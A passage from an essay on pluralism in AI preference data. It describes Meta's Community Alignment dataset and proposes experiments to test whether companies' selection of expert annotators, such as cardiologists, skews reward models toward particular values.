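Meta's Community Alignment dataset applies several of these remedies on a large scale. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, it contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. Annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The team balanced a subset of 2,215 annotators by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can study how opinions differ on the same prompt.

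The project's most important finding is that models' answers cover a narrower range of values than people's preferences do. Before building the dataset, the team had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the same countries. Each participant chose among answers that expressed different values, such as a religious or a secular reply to someone grieving. People's preferences varied widely within every country. When the researchers gave the same prompts to 21 leading models, the English answers fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive part of the range and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

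A representative pool can't correct this by choosing among such answers. If all four replies to the daughter soften the news, a family that wants the figure can only pick the soft reply it dislikes least. The team showed the effect by training models to favour particular values. With ordinary sets of answers, the trained models beat the originals only about as often as chance would predict. When the researchers instead had one model write four answers that represented diverse values, the success rate rose to between 70% and 90%. An AI judge chose the preferred answers in this experiment, so the improvement came from the set of answers offered and not from a change of annotators.

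Companies can copy this method cheaply, and it should be useful for experts too. Before a company spends more on recruiting cardiologists with different views, it should check that the replies it shows them differ in candour.

### Paying a random sample of a profession

To find out how far its experts differ from their profession, a company could draw a random sample of cardiologists from a medical register and pay them enough that most would take part. These cardiologists would judge the same pairs of answers as the company's contractors, including some pairs that differ only in accuracy and others that differ only in candour. It would be best to compare their judgements with the labels the contractors gave in their first week.

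The high pay is essential because the more of the sample that takes part, the less the result depends on the views of those who don't. Suppose 60% of participants prefer the immediate figure. If 80% of the sample took part, the share for the whole sample must lie between 48% and 68%, whatever the others prefer. If only 20% took part, it could be anywhere from 12% to 92%. With 400 participants, chance adds about five percentage points of uncertainty either way. Paying them $500 an hour for two hours each would cost $400,000, a fifth of what Mercor says it pays its contractors in a day.

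None of the expert projects described so far has done this. HealthBench, GDPval and *Chain of Alignment* all used experts the researchers had selected. Meta's survey comes closer, but it sampled the public rather than a profession. A company may have run such a test privately, and it would have little reason to publish an embarrassing result.

### Training with and without rejected annotators

A company could also test its own filter by paying rejected cardiologists to label the same pairs as accepted ones, then comparing a reward model trained on the accepted group with one trained on both. The two models should start from the same base model and learn from the same number of labels for each pair. Training several more models on random halves of the accepted group would show how much scores vary by chance. If the two models differ on candour by more than that, the filter is also selecting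 for values.

Several published experiments come close. Ali and colleagues trained one set of models on all ratings and another only on answers whose raters agreed completely. On the study's scale, toxicity fell by 0.242 with all the ratings and by 0.039 with the unanimous ones. But raters agreed completely on only about one answer in seven, so the second set of models had far less training data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of chatbots built to be engaging, compared reward models trained on unanimous labels with ones trained on one randomly chosen label per pair, and found that data with lower agreement could still guide training effectively. Both studies removed answers on which raters disagreed, but neither removed the raters themselves.

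Other researchers have filtered people. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of the 227 annotators in MultiPref, gave less weight to a substantial minority of them, and reported that this produced better models. *Users as Annotators* (2025) varied how strictly it filtered people by attentiveness. The best cutoff depended on how many people were careless, and filtering too strictly did harm, as did filtering too leniently. These experiments measured overall performance, which can improve while a model moves away from a minority's values.

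None of these studies trained a model on the judgments of experts a company had rejected. Suppliers already have some of the data needed for such a study, because applicants label test items before they learn whether they have passed. But those items usually have official answers and are probably too few to train on, so a supplier would also have to pay some rejected applicants for a few more hours of work.
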